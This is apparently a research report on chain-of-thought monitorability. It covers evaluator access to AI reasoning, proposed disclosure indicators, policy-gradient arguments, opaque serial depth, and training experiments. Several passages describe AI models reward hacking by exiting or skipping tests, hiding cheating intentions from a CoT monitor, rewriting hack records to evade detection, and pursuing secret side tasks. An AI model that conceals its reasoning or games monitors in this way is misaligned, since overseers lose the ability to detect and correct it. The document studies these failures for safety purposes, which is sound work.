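Evaluators get access by agreement, and the terms vary. In a pilot risk assessment by METR, the participating developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought. Google DeepMind has said it may provide raw reasoning to help evaluators put an upper limit on a model's hidden capabilities, if that is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks.

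Outside reviewers who are given access cannot always publish what they find. During the review inside OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and the researchers' devices could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

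An evaluator also needs access to the model itself before it can examine the model's reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to organisations in the United States. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Trump administration has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

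AISI did get to examine Astra's raw reasoning text. An account of its findings quoted by The Stack describes the reasoning as "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". The next disagreement was about the tools AISI could use to read it.

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported on 24 November that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Long agent runs produce far more text than a team can read, so restricting which software may process the reasoning in practice restricts the choice of monitor. An institute that tests several companies' models would also want to use the same monitor for all of them, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the monitor rather than the models.

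AISI is also concerned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra committing violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. The magazine points out that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason why the monitor did worse with the reasoning.

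Shared blind spots could explain the result, but so could reasoning persuasive enough to mislead any monitor. To separate these explanations, AISI would need to give the same reasoning to another company's model, which the restriction ruled out. Exame does not report OpenAI's reason for the request. OpenAI may have feared distillation, because a rival's hosted model would process the reasoning on the rival's servers. Running an open-weight monitor on AISI's own computers would avoid that risk, but OpenAI's reported terms excluded that too.

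### A proposal for standard disclosures

Under these private arrangements, everyone else has to rely on what developers choose to publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a standard set of disclosures. Its first version appeared in July 2026, and the updated version covers developments up to October. The paper treats successful monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator for developers to report, ideally every quarter or with every new model.

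| Condition | What the developer would disclose | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex problems | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the base architecture, to qualified third parties | Whether the model still reasons in text, and how much it could do without it |
| The reasoning is in readable human language | Average legibility score from 0 to 4, for several kinds of task | The score, by grading the same raw text again |
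| The reasoning is faithful | Results from a set of tests, before and after post-training | The results, with raw text and suitable access to both versions of the model |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor in standard scenarios | The share, with access to the monitor as well as the model |
| The reasoning adds something to the record of actions | Detection with actions only, reasoning only, and full context | The difference, with the raw text and the record of actions |

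The last column depends on the first row because legibility, faithfulness, detection and the benefit to the monitor all have to be measured on the raw text. Without that text, an outsider can read the developer's scores but cannot reproduce them. Davies and Bearman would give access to governments, accredited researchers, evaluators working inside the companies and independent verification organisations. They added the architecture details because some newer designs can do more of their reasoning internally while still writing a chain of thought, so text in the channel could give false reassurance.

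Faithfulness requires several tests because it can fail in different ways:

- A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by giving the model a hint that changes its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.
- A model may need to write the text in order to compute its answer, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether performance falls as expected.
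- A model may hide information in its exact choice of words. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the original wording was doing work that a reader could not see.

An evaluator who wants to alter or paraphrase the reasoning must be able to read it and give the changed text back to the model. This is easy with an open-weight model, but an evaluator of Claude would need special arrangements because of Anthropic's signature check. Comparing a model before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, also requires a version that the public never receives.

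The proposal defines uplift as the change in a monitor's detection rate when it has the reasoning as well as the actions. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 staged violations from actions alone and 85 when it also has the reasoning, the uplift is 25 percentage points. In AISI's simulation, the monitor caught 81% without the reasoning and 49% with it, an uplift of −32 points. Uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitors have become better at judging actions. The proposal therefore calls for reporting both detection rates and including at least one scenario in which the reasoning is biased.

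### How far disclosure has come

Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a validated method existed, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely developers were to adopt it. About ten researchers, including some at leading AI companies, commented on the highest-scoring candidates. Only scores of 1 and 5 had written definitions, so scores of 2 to 4 reflect the scorers' judgement. The chain of conditions matters more than the exact ranking, because it would stay the same with somewhat different indicators.

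Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found full disclosure from all three on uplift and partial disclosure on the other four indicators. "Partial" could mean that a company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper but not in a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The proposal's claim that every indicator has been reported by at least one developer is therefore a weak one. OpenAI was the first to include uplift in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Even on uplift, the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, mostly in private tests, so readers cannot compare their results directly.

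Under the proposal, developers would describe important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use, but not whether the monitor sees all the relevant activity. A company could therefore report an excellent detection rate while agents exploited a flaw like the one METR and Redwood found. The proposal also lets developers choose their own tests, partly to make it harder for them to train towards one benchmark, but this makes their results harder to compare. The five indicators do not include training pressure on the reasoning. They mostly detect a loss of monitorability and do not identify its cause.

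OpenAI disclosed that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, drew heavy criticism, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability, although disclosure at least lets others respond.

Other researchers want more from developers. Greenblatt and colleagues want externally verified figures for "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They also want each developer to publish a policy on which architectures might reduce monitorability and how it would weigh that loss against better performance. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan propose requiring developers to show that any move away from chain of thought preserves monitorability. A developer would then need that evidence before adopting an architecture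 like the one reported for Astra.

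## Theoretical arguments for and against a fixed boundary

There are two arguments for a fixed boundary between reasoning and answer. The first is that a grader that never sees the reasoning cannot reward it for looking good. The second is that a model has to write out the steps of a hard task, so a monitor that reads the text will find them. The mathematics of training weakens the first argument, and the second has little to do with the boundary.

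### What a grader that sees only the answer can reward

The shielding argument runs as follows:

1. Reasoning loses its candour when training rewards it for looking good.
2. The boundary lets software remove the reasoning before grading, so the reward depends on the answer alone.
3. A reward that depends on the answer alone puts no pressure on the reasoning to look good.
4. Reasoning that starts out candid therefore stays candid.

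OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* accepts the first premise and concludes from it that, because it is hard to tell when reasoning has become obfuscated, developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up whatever they could gain from strongly optimising the chain of thought itself. The premise about removing the reasoning holds as long as the parser works. The third premise, about how training changes a model, is too strong, as a short derivation shows.

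Let p(c|x) be the probability that the model writes reasoning c after prompt x, and p(y|x,c) the probability that it then gives answer y. The reward R(y) depends only on the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward J:

J = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|x,c) · R(y), summed over every possible c and y

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. R(y) does not depend on the weights, so only the two probabilities contribute to the gradient of J. For any probability p, ∇p equals p · ∇log p, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This gives:

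∇J = E[ R(y) · ( ∇log p(c|x) + ∇log p(y|x,c) ) ]

E is the average over the reasoning and answers the model itself produces. The term ∇log p(c|x) is the direction that makes the reasoning more likely, and the reward multiplies it even though the grader is not given the reasoning.

Averaging over the answers that can follow a piece of reasoning turns the reasoning term into E[ V(c) · ∇log p(c|x) ], where V(c) is the average reward after reasoning c. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a training method that uses a quantity like V(c) directly, rewarding a piece of reasoning by the probability that the model will give the correct answer after it. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise splits its gradient into a term for the reasoning and a term for the tokens of a reference answer.

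An answer-only reward can therefore change the reasoning in two ways. The reasoning term reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede rewarded answers, so if planning a shortcut makes the tests pass more often, training makes such plans more common. The answer term changes the weights that produce the answer, and because the same network generates both channels, this can change the reasoning too.

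The reasoning term depends on how useful the reasoning is, as the shielding argument requires. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning under an outcome reward to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes without grading them directly. But if the reasoning has no influence on the answer, V(c) is the same for every c and the term averages to zero. The reward then does not favour an honest explanation over filler, which is consistent with the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

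### An example with two trajectories

Suppose the coding agent has taken its leap-year shortcut, and the training process samples two trajectories, each a complete attempt with reasoning and an answer. The grader reads only the answers, and gives a score of 1 to a report that omits the special case and 0 to one that admits it.

| | Reasoning names the shortcut | Answer names the shortcut | Reward |
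|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Trajectory 2 | No | Yes | 0 |

At the start, the model names the shortcut with a probability of 50% in each channel. In this toy model, a weight a sets the probability for the reasoning through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and a separate weight b does the same for the answer. Both weights start at 0. At that point, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for naming the shortcut and −0.5 for leaving it out. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the two trajectories gives:

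- for a: (1 × 0.5 + 0 × −0.5) / 2 = 0.25
- for b: (1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.5) / 2 = −0.25

After a training step of size 1, a is 0.25 and b is −0.25. The model now names the shortcut in its reasoning 56% of the time and in its answer 44% of the time. Both the shielding and the split-behaviour hypotheses predict this pattern, in which the reasoning is more candid than the answer.

If a single weight sets both probabilities instead, the contributions of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel and both channels stay at 50%. But with only two trajectories, the link between candid reasoning and reward may be a coincidence. If naming the shortcut in the reasoning has no effect on the answer, the reasoning's contribution averages to zero over many trajectories and only the answer's −0.25 remains. Both probabilities then fall to 44%, so the reasoning becomes less candid even though no grader penalised it.

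Real networks fall somewhere between separate weights and a single shared weight, so the derivation cannot give the size of the spillover. Researchers have to measure it by training models and grading only their answers.

How well the shield works also depends on the kind of grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as unit tests and proof checkers, from learned reward models, and describes hybrids that run the tests and then ask a learned judge about style, explanation or safety. A unit test doesn't measure how an answer sounds, so it creates much less polish that could spread to the reasoning than a learned judge of style does. The shield should therefore work better for models trained mostly on mathematics and code than for models also trained on the tone of their replies.

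The derivation also covers only a single training run. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers may use a CoT monitor to find and fix exploits in their training environments. Over several runs, this could select for reasoning that reveals less, because the exploits left unfixed are the ones the monitor missed. This could happen even if no reward in any of the runs depended on the reasoning.

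### The channel marker as a cue

The conditional-behaviour argument is that training on the answer may fail to carry over to the reasoning, which is the opposite of the spillover concern. The marker that opens the answer influences what the model writes next. If the grader reads only what follows that marker, a model that behaves well only after it can earn as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere. The model may therefore learn the narrower habit and reason in ways it would never display in an answer.

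A few tokens can switch a model's behaviour, as Qwen3's empty think block does, but Qwen3 learned that switch from examples made to teach it. For the argument to hold, a model would have to learn the distinction from a reward that does not explicitly encode it.

The claim that both habits earn the same reward also holds only in some cases. Reasoning influences the answer, so a bad plan that leads to a visibly bad answer has a low V(c), and training makes it rarer. The argument applies where the grader cannot detect the difference, as with the leap-year shortcut, which passes every test. Even when two habits earn equal reward, the reward does not determine which one the model learns. Shared weights favour the general habit, because training that strengthens good conduct in the answer may also strengthen it elsewhere.

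One objection to the boundary therefore weakens as the other strengthens. The more the model applies what it learns from training on its answers to its reasoning, the better its conduct there should be, but the reasoning will also become more polished and less candid. An advocate of the boundary would want good aims to carry over without the habit of looking good, but nothing in the gradient separates the two.

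Removing the boundary would not solve the problem, because in a single undivided reply the model could still use other cues, such as the phrase "so the answer is", to tell working from conclusion. The grader would also read the working, which would put direct pressure on the model to make it look good. Similarly, training the reasoning to sound like the answer might keep the model in one character throughout, if a developer wants that, but it would also put pressure on the chain of thought.

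### Reasoning that is unpressured and reasoning that seems unread

If a model trained only on its answers writes candid reasoning, one explanation is that nothing in training has made the reasoning less candid. Another is that the model treats its answer as public and its reasoning as private, and holds back only where it expects a reader.

The second explanation requires much more of the model. It must have some representation of who reads which part, a goal that a reader might obstruct, and enough control over its reasoning text to leave things out. However, the two kinds of candour look the same in a log until the model's information about its readers changes.

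| Change | If the reasoning is candid because it is unpressured | If it is candid because it seems unread |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that a monitor reads the reasoning | Little change | Less candour at once, without any training |
| The prompt states that the reasoning is private | Little change | More candour, unless the model already assumed privacy |
| Training begins to reward reasoning for looking good | Candour declines as training goes on | Candour declines, and may do so sooner if the model recognises the grader as a reader |
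| The model cannot do the task without writing out the steps | The steps stay in plain view | The steps stay in the text, but the model may disguise them |

Whether a developer can safely announce monitoring depends on why the model's reasoning is candid. If the reasoning is candid because nothing pressures it to be otherwise, it will stay candid under monitoring as long as the developer keeps the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Candour that depends on apparent privacy will last only until the model learns about the monitor. Korbak and colleagues note that it might learn this from training or from a statement in the prompt. It could also learn from published descriptions of monitoring in its training data.

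The predictions are harder to test than the table suggests. Telling a model that someone reads its reasoning can work as an instruction to write for a reader, so the model may tidy up its reasoning even when it has nothing to hide. To distinguish this from concealment, an experimenter would have to check whether the model leaves out misconduct in particular or tidies everything. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may not believe the statement or may be unable to control its reasoning well enough to act on it.

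### Why hard tasks put steps into the text

The necessity argument promises something that does not depend on why a model is candid:

1. Without writing anything down, a model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. The most harmful acts require more steps than that.
3. The text that a model writes as it works means what it appears to mean.
4. A monitor that reads the text can therefore see a model working towards the most harmful acts.

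The necessity argument would apply even to a model that wanted to hide its plans, but it does not support a boundary. A model can use any text that it reads back as working memory, including an answer, a code comment or a file of notes, so the argument supports reading all of this text. The reasoning channel is only the most likely place to find the steps, and the place where there is the least pressure to make them look harmless.

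Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express the limit on unwritten steps mathematically in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and define its depth as the length of the longest chain in which each operation uses the previous one's result. Operations that can run in parallel add no extra depth. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because both pairs can be added at the same time before their sums are combined.

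For example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer contributes 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second contributes 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function. The output contributes 3, for the same steps without the activation function. A language model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between interpretable points, such as tokens.

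They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the model with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. A 27-fold increase in parameters raises the bound by a factor of only 2.6, because ordinary scaling makes these models much wider but not much deeper. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to the bound for the largest model.

The depth of 11,662 is a number of arithmetic operations, and no one knows how to convert it into steps of a plan, so the premise about harmful acts remains largely a matter of judgement. Complexity theory gives the premise some support, because under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain problems, including a general form of planning. But these results describe what happens as problems grow, and a particular cyberattack has a fixed size. A model might also have memorised much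 of the plan. Researchers can test the premise more directly with tasks that a model fails unless it writes out its reasoning.

The limit on unwritten steps holds for standard Transformers but not for every architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapted the measure so that developers could calculate it before training a model. For a standard Transformer with L layers, an internal width of d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation:

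depth ≈ L · (4 · log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

A hypothetical model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width raises the depth only to 5,160. If the model instead passed its internal state directly from one step to the next, with no token in between, its depth after 1,000 steps would be 4.92 million. Looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before each token, are an intermediate case because their depth grows with the number of loops.

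Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that the figure has grown slowly in recent years. They find it somewhat concerning that Kimi K3 is deeper than its number of layers would suggest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is less than twice that of GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra's predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were. They think such an increase may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but consider the cause unclear.

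Depth does not show whether the text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, assume that it does because models are pretrained on human writing, and they judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave the effect of reasoning training out of their measure. They count reasoning as interpretable even if it becomes garbled during reinforcement learning, because otherwise no one could calculate the depth in advance. A model can therefore have a low depth even when its reasoning is unreadable.

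### Information that does not help the monitor

Even if a model needs its reasoning and writes it in plain English, the text may not cover what a monitor is checking for. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that shows this gap in the necessity argument.

Their central quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, C the reasoning and Y the model's answer or action. Let A be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the code contains a special case. A depends only on the prompt and the output. The monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. The benefit of the reasoning, δ, is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees it minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the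 prompt. Anwar and colleagues show that:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(A;C|X) )

Here I(A;C|X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning cannot help. If it is 0.005 nats, the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points. The bound is loose when the mutual information is large. For example, if a property is present half the time and the reasoning fully reveals it, the formula allows a gain of 118 points, while the true gain is 50.

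The information that the reasoning carries about the output as a whole splits into two parts:

I(Y;C|X) = I(A;C|X) + I(Y;C|A,X)

The last term is information about everything in the output except the property of interest. If a model needs its reasoning to produce the output, the two must share some mutual information, so the left-hand side is above zero. But all of that information may be in the last term, so mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Suppose the coding agent uses its reasoning only to pick one of two variable names, and adds a special case in half of its runs whatever the reasoning contains. An ideal monitor can tell from the reasoning which name will appear in the code, but it can only guess whether the code will contain the special case, and is right 50% of the time.

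If the reasoning carries no information about the output, V(c) is constant and the reward cannot shape the reasoning through the reasoning term of the policy gradient. In general, an outcome reward can shape the same reasoning that could help a monitor.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the gap between real monitors and the ideal one to two sources of error. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning. If this agent regularly used "handle the date in the usual way" to mean adding a special case, a monitor that did not know this would have a large information gap. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output even when it knows what the output will be. A monitor might correctly expect the special case but mistake it for a legitimate fix. The loss of accuracy is at most √( 2 · (information gap + elicitation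 error) ), so it is small when both errors are small.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models have little ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The jury of models that accepted a false claim about null characters made this kind of error. If a model does develop a private code, the best monitor in theory is a copy of the model, because there is no information gap between them. The copy may still misjudge what it understands. AISI's concern about blind spots shared within a model family is about this elicitation error, which using a copy does not reduce.

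The framework's theorems apply only to properties of the output, which limits their use for safety. They do not cover a monitor that looks for a motive or for signs that the model knows it is being tested. They also imply that an ideal monitor with access to the output never does worse than one that has only the reasoning, so the practical value of the reasoning channel must come from being easier to read. A perfect reader could learn from the code everything that the sentence about 29 February says, but the sentence saves an ordinary monitor from having to work it out.

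Anwar and colleagues argue against the advice to leave reasoning alone. In two of their three main training environments, monitors lost accuracy even though the reward depended only on the output. They propose rewarding reasoning for making the model's own output more predictable. They prove that if this training only adds information to the reasoning, an ideal monitor cannot get worse at detecting any property of the output. The proof does not cover training that removes some content while adding more, and the additions may be hard for a real monitor to read. The method also needs a boundary between reasoning and output, because the software has to separate them to calculate how well the reasoning predicts the output.

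## Training experiments in which the reward reaches the reasoning

Anwar and colleagues would reward reasoning for being informative, but OpenAI researchers have warned since 2025 against strong training pressure of any kind on the chain of thought. The warning came from an experiment in which they deliberately made the reward depend on the reasoning, by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating.

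### The experiment behind the rule

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model related to OpenAI's o3-mini as a coding agent. In each task, the agent had to write code for a software project, and it earned its reward when the project's unit tests passed. The agent discovered reward hacks, ways to earn a reward without doing the intended work. Two worked in many tasks, and training made them common. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that caused the tests to be skipped.

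To catch the hacks, the researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, as a monitor. Its recall, the share of actual hacks that it flagged, was 60% when it had only the agent's actions and 95% when it also had the reasoning. The agent often stated its plan outright, so the monitor did not need to understand the code as well as the agent did.

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a little of this training, the agent became more capable and cheated less, but after more training it learned what they call obfuscated reward hacking. It still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

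The derivation for answer-only rewards, extended to this case, helps to explain the result. Let S(c) be a score for the reasoning alone, such as −1 when the monitor finds an intention to cheat and 0 otherwise. Training now raises the average of R(y) + S(c), and the gradient becomes:

∇J = E[ (V(c) + S(c)) · ∇log p(c|x) ] + E[ R(y) · ∇log p(y|x,c) ]

S(c) has the same value whatever answer follows, so its contribution to the answer term averages to zero and it affects only the reasoning term. The penalty therefore changes the code only indirectly, because the code depends on the reasoning and the same weights produce both.

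Suppose the coding agent with the leap-year problem passes the tests in 40% of attempts when it tries an honest repair, and always passes when it writes the special case. It earns one point for passing and loses one point if its reasoning mentions the special case.

| Attempt | Average reward from the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning plans an honest repair, and the code follows the plan | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
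| The reasoning plans the special case, and the code contains it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The reasoning plans an honest repair, but the code contains the special case | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Open cheating would otherwise earn more than honest work, but the penalty makes it earn less, so the agent becomes more honest as long as it hardly ever cheats without saying so. But because models sample their outputs, a few attempts will eventually combine innocent reasoning with the special case. Those attempts earn the most, so training makes them more common. A harsher penalty would not help, because the monitor reads the same innocent plan in the honest attempt and the concealed one, and the penalty lowers the score only for open cheating.

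Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite four other studies in which training against a monitor lowered monitorability. Anthropic saw a similar difference between light and heavy optimisation without training a model. In tests described in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks so that the monitor used during training would be less likely to flag them. A single attempt lowered the detection rates, but every hack still counted as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor, but a developer who did would be giving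 the model similar repeated feedback.

Baker and colleagues based their case for the "monitorability tax" on this result. In 2026, when OpenAI began to report CoT controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues restated the company's commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning. They cautioned that such pressure during training could make even a model with little control over its reasoning text hard to monitor.

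The misconduct in this experiment is fairly easy to find in reasoning, because an agent that ends a program early to avoid its tests will often have written a plan to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) classes this as an explicit setting, in contrast to implicit ones such as a multiple-choice test where the position of an option sways the model. In such a test the model may never write anything about position, so there would be no revealing sentence for a penalty to remove. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well monitors detect biases, with or without CoT pressure.

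### Predicting when pressure on the reasoning breaks monitoring

In some later experiments, models kept reasoning legibly even though their training rewarded them for doing otherwise. Researchers have since proposed a way to predict before training whether reasoning will stay legible, based on two parts of the reward. The output reward depends only on the final output, and the CoT reward depends only on the text of the reasoning.

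The idea is that an output reward favours whatever computation leads to a good result, including computation the model carries out in its reasoning, while a CoT reward favours certain words. The prediction depends on whether words that earn the CoT reward can still describe the computation that earns the output reward.

| Relation between the rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
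|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward | A penalty for mentioning a hack, where the tests reward the hack | It falls |
| Orthogonal | Some reasoning scores well and also describes the computation accurately | A reward for writing only in capital letters | No change |
| Aligned | Reasoning that scores well makes the model perform computations that improve the output | A penalty for errors in the steps of a derivation | It rises |

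Writing in capital letters is a clear example of the orthogonal case, because an agent can still state in capitals that it is about to cheat. The experiment by Baker and colleagues is a case of conflict, because the tests rewarded cheating while any honest description of the cheating would be penalized.

The researchers tested the predictions in two environments. In one, models wrote code with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone could later exploit, and a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, models tracked a coin through a series of flips to work out its final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Some models learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and others through in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt without any change to its weights.

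Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, for example, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. These results are stronger evidence that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability than that aligned rewards improve it, since the researchers did not report a clear gain from the aligned rewards. The reasoning may already have been too easy to monitor for them to improve it much.

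The framework reconciles the earlier findings in two ways. First, experiments that seemed to apply the same kind of pressure may have used rewards that related to each other differently. Second, the researchers consistently found conflicting rewards harder to optimise than the others. Models start with a strong tendency to write out the important steps, so a model that kept writing them out in an earlier study may have been trained too weakly or too briefly to learn to hide them.

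This second explanation makes the framework harder to refute, because anyone can attribute a failed prediction of collapse to weak pressure. A stricter test would set the amount of training in advance and predict how far monitorability should fall. Developers can use the existing evidence to rank kinds of reward by risk, but not to determine how much training is safe.

By these definitions, a format reward is normally orthogonal, because an agent can describe its shortcut honestly between think tags. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is normally orthogonal too. A length penalty is orthogonal if the limit leaves room for the steps the problem requires and conflicts with the output reward if it does not, so the same penalty could be harmless on easy problems and harmful on difficult ones.

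The effect of a penalty on cheating depends on whether cheating code can pass the tests. If a flaw in the tests lets it pass, the penalty conflicts with the reward for passing. Otherwise, an agent loses nothing by planning honest code. A developer therefore needs to know about the flaw to predict the penalty's effect, but finding such flaws is one of the main uses of a CoT monitor. It is safer to use the monitor to find the flaw, repair the tests, and keep the monitor's output out of the reward. This still leaves the selection problem that Korbak and colleagues raised in their position paper.

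The framework also assumes that the reasoning is transparent at the start, and it focuses on computation that the model has to do in writing. The model performs worse without that text, which may be one reason why conflicting rewards were hard to optimise. The leap-year shortcut needs no written working, so an agent could stop mentioning it and still do as well on the tests. Weaker pressure might therefore be enough to make an agent stop disclosing this kind of shortcut.

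Even a conflict may not lead to concealment. Anwar and colleagues found that their reward for predictable output prevented obfuscation even when they also trained against a monitor. This makes sense in the leap-year example, where concealment would escape the penalty but lose some of the reward for predictability, because reasoning that plans an honest repair is a poor guide to code with a special case. Their result suggests that the total reward matters more than whether any part of it depends on the reasoning. A developer would still have to balance the rewards correctly, and if a mistake taught the model to hide things, reading the reasoning would not reveal the mistake.

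### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had mistakenly graded some of their models' reasoning during training. These accidents are natural experiments on a scale that few outside researchers could afford, though neither company had planned a comparison.

Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to judge which response is better and could therefore favour reasoning that sounds good. The same error had already occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

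Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders had read the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Anthropic says it does not know whether the exposure made Mythos Preview harder to monitor. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret side task while a monitor watches, Mythos Preview's success rate with long reasoning was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second test of this kind, it scored slightly above or below the previous Claude Opus model, depending on the setting. On mathematics problems, it did just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase,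 so it was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words there.

The rise to 3.8% is weak evidence that the error did damage. Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6, and greater capability alone could explain better concealment. Opus 4.6 is also a poor control because its training had the same error. A proper test would compare two versions of Mythos Preview that differ only in whether their training had the error.

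OpenAI scanned past training runs with an automated system that detects training on the chain of thought, and found that some language-model graders had mistakenly received the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account, which Redwood staff read in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI had begun its controllability reports with that model, while restating its commitment to keep pressure off the reasoning. Redwood had also publicly praised OpenAI, in its criticism of Anthropic, for apparently avoiding the problem, but neither the commitment nor the praise was evidence that the software worked as intended.

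OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done substantial harm. It found no easily measurable difference between the rewards given by graders that could read the reasoning and those given by graders that could not. The model's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

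Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for OpenAI's monitorability metric, called g-mean². In its simplest form, as Yan and Hewitt define it, the metric is a product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. The metric summarises many cases, so it can stay steady while a model stops mentioning something rare.

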